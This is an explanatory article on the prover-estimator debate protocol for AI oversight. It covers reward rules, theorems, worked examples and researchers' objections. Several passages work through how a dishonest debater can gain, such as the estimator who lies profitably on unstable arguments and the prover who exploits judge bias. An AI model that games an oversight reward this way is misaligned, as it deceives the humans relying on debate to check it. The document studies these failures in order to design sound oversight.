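The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rewards reported probabilities in a debate between two AI systems with similar, limited computing power. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only states how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. He never has to say which subclaim is false.

Let d be the number of levels and ρ the agreed limit on sensitivity. Before the first round, Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw picks yes with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾. The debate then goes through levels k = d, d − 1, …, 1:

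1. Alice bets that Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low or too high, or says that it is about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the ones before it. Together, these fix the probability of every combination of answers.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination with Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict v, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
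5. If Alice bet "too low", she receives ρ⁻ᵏ × (v − p). If she bet "too high", she receives ρ⁻ᵏ × (p − v). If she made no bet, she receives nothing.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob's overall probability for it becomes the next one in dispute.

The payment in step 5 measures how consistent Bob's estimates are. If Bob gave the main claim a probability of 0.2 but his estimates for the subclaims imply that it is true 90% of the time, a bet of "too low" earns 0.7 × ρ⁻ᵏ on average.

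At the bottom, Alice bets once more, and the human judge answers the last subclaim. The judge's answer replaces v, and the payment now has a factor of 1. Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a late payment can outweigh earlier losses.

### Why honesty pays for stable arguments

The claim supported by 66 of 99 papers has a sensitivity of 3.88. If ρ = 4, d = 1 and both debaters are honest, Alice receives 1/16, or 0.0625, from the first draw and nothing afterwards.

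Now suppose Bob gives the true claim a probability of only 0.2. This reduces Alice's first payment to 0.0125 on average, and she bets that his probability is too low. Bob has two main options:

- He can be honest about the papers. The simulated verdict is then always "true", which contradicts his 0.2, and Alice earns 0.8/4 = 0.2. Her total is 0.2125.
- He can stay consistent by declaring a random group of 17 supporting papers wrong with probability 0.8. The simulated verdict is then true 20% of the time, and the consistency payment is zero on average. But his probability for each supporting paper is now about 0.79. Alice picks one, the judge confirms it, and she earns about 0.21, for a total of 0.219.

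Either way, Bob pays more than three times as much as he would have paid for honesty.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose Bob's probability for the current claim is off by e, and his probabilities for the subclaims are off by at most e′. Stability means that the simulated verdict is wrong with probability at most ρe′, so Alice's consistency payment is at least ρ⁻ᵏ(e − ρe′). Bob can reduce this payment by increasing e′, but at the next level he loses ρ⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾e′ for an error of e′, exactly what he saved. An initial lie of size e therefore saves him ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾e at the start but later loses him at least ρ⁻ᵈe, so he has a net loss whenever ρ is above 1.

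### How Bob answers a flaw he cannot find

In the factoring example, a primality test tells Bob that Alice's claim is false, but he doesn't know which of her two ranges contains the factor. In prover-estimator debate, he doesn't have to name one, and he gives the main claim a probability of 0. If both ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, he says that exactly one subclaim is false, each with probability 1/2. His estimates always make the main claim false, so Alice can't show that they are inconsistent. She then has to bet on one range, to which Bob has assigned a probability of 1/2. If she can't locate the factor either, her bets are right half the time and earn nothing on average.

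Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can handle every strategy Alice could use this way. Their construction starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth with an average advantage of at least δ, the construction shifts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. A theorem about online gradient descent, a standard optimization method, limits the number of shifts to about 2^q/δ². After the last shift, no such test gives Alice an advantage of δ or more.

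Nobody can carry out this construction, because measuring Alice's advantage requires the correct answers. It only proves that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large. Training would have to find him, or an estimator about as good, from the rewards alone.

Bob also needs the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, which fits a debate between two copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

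### The July 2026 theorem

The July 2026 version gives two guarantees. The first is that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly, and uses decompositions with sensitivity at most ρ, her expected reward is at least ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The second guarantee limits every strategy of Alice's, honest or not. For any η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

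(share of questions she answers correctly) × ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ + η.

His strategy is a circuit that may call Alice's functions and whose size is at most a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. A dishonest Alice may still gain η, so η has to be small compared with the honest reward. The table uses three levels and sets η to 1% of that reward.

| | ρ = 4 | ρ = 50 |
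|---|---|---|
| Honest reward | 1/256, or 0.0039 | 1/6,250,000, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| η | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/η² | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |

At these settings, suppose Alice can solve 99% of the questions and stable arguments exist for 99%. Suppose also that her result falls short of her best result against an adapting Bob by at most 1% of the honest reward, and that Bob is equally close to his best. Then Alice answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

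The difference between the columns is even larger than the table shows, because sensitivity can't exceed the number of subclaims. A sensitivity of 50 requires at least 50 subclaims, which makes the exponential factor 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Under majority vote, seven subclaims, four of them true, give a sensitivity of 4, but the bound for a question of 1,000 bits is still about 9 × 10¹⁹ before multiplying by the unknown constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the effort comparable to Alice's because it grows only polynomially with n when q is fixed. It is still far too large to be practical, so whether the protocol is useful depends on whether training finds much smaller estimators than the proof provides.

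For an exact count, the bets give a larger reward than the Brier score, though still an exponentially small one, because Bob's loss is proportional to his error rather than to its square. If Alice halves the inputs of a 40-bit circuit at each level, ρ is 2 and d is 40, so her honest reward is 2⁻⁴¹. In Azar and Micali's protocol, misreporting the count by one input lowers the prover's reward by 2⁻⁸⁰. Like their prover, Alice has to know all the counts.

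The second guarantee is weaker than that of Li and colleagues' newer protocol in two ways. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Bob may do badly on some of them. It also requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy after she has chosen it (a Stackelberg game), so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for every update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under their protocol, where honesty is the best strategy against any opponent.

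### True arguments that earn too little

Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a true claim, and the debate still uses ρ = 4 and d = 1. Bob can say that the claim has probability 0, then pick one of the 50 papers at random and declare it wrong. The simulated verdict is then always "false", which matches his stated probability, and his probability for each supporting paper is 0.98. Alice can earn only 0.02 by betting on a paper. That is less than a third of the 0.0625 she would have received from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying.

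Alice gains nothing by giving the false answer instead, because an honest Bob would then give the claim a probability of 1, leaving her with neither the first payment nor a profitable bet. The limit on what false answers can earn holds even when the argument is unstable. Instability can therefore stop the protocol from rewarding true answers, but it doesn't make false ones profitable against a well-trained Bob.

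Developers could detect this failure from Alice's average reward. If she can't find stable arguments that she knows how to defend, her reward falls below the known honest level, which shows that training has not succeeded. This check depends on Bob playing well, since a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability by conditional probabilities. It covered only errors that stay below ε for each subclaim, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. Bob doesn't have to keep to this limit. He can say that a particular paper has a 1% chance of being wrong and that, if it is wrong, 16 others are wrong too.

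With 66 supporting papers, these 17 errors reverse the verdict, so it is wrong 1% of the time. If each paper independently had a 1% chance of error, the probability of 17 or more errors would be below 10⁻¹⁸. The argument would count as extremely stable under the old definition, which doesn't account for Bob's clustered errors. Alice can't exploit them either, because a random draw rarely reaches the case where the conditional probabilities are far off.

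The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each answer without conditioning on the others. It allows the errors to be correlated in any way, which gives the bound on ρ used in the sensitivity check. Honest Alice now looks for the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. The exponential factor in Bob's circuit size rose from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q) because he has to produce the whole distribution over combinations of answers.

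The correction also changed which arguments qualify. The first version required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the claim. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose verdict can change, and short chains are allowed. An AND of three true subclaims has ρ = 3, and Alice gets a smaller reward because of the extra sensitivity.

The first version also described how to make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then does depend on the assumption that the evidence is independent, because the protocol can't check this. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges could tell.

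### Barnes's objection and the replies

Barnes, who with Christiano had described the obfuscated arguments problem, praised the technical work but thought the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was "a bit misleading". In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in their original post, which asked how a judge could distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects everything that might be obfuscated is safe, but it doesn't make this distinction.

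In the primality example, the proof that the test is correct is as fragile as the claim that no range contains a factor, but debaters who understand the mathematics could quickly find any flaw in the proof. Prover-estimator debate treats both arguments as unstable. Barnes hopes for a protocol that accepts long, fragile arguments when the debaters would know where any flaw was.

Irving agreed with her comment. He said the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been underpowered to detect the problem. In reply to another reader, he added that an argument must be compact as well as stable.

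Pfau asked why Barnes didn't consider the result a substantial update. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation only threatens the protocol's ability to reward true arguments, which most people familiar with the problem had not realized. Or, he wrote, she might have found the proof that a small Bob exists too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of recognizing honest arguments. Her objection still holds for the primality example after the July 2026 theorem. But the theorem shows that a bounded Bob can respond to an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, which the earlier recursive protocols had not achieved.

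Another reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that if human judges rate every claim with a negative tone as improbable, Alice can word her subclaims so that the judges' answers contradict each other. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving accepted that systematic bias can make even the full tree of human judgments unsafe, before any debate shortens it, and called this a big issue. He thought some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of bias.

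### The missing experiments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues listed experiments with language models from 2023 and 2024. These provide some evidence that debate helps limited judges assess other models' answers, but none of them tests the prover-estimator rules. Li and colleagues also mention large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. This resembles debate, but it has no estimator rewarded for reporting probabilities.

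Brown-Cohen and Irving think the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a practical training method. They suggest keeping its main features: a prover who chooses where to continue, an estimator who expresses uncertainty, and rewards for predicting the direction of inconsistencies. Bob's probabilities could come from repeated samples of a model's answers or from the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false".

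Barnes would like experiments with well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She would ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, not only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant amount. Pfau expects that, without debate, language models will carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions. For him, the practical question is how many resources it takes to make that generalization more reliable through debate training.
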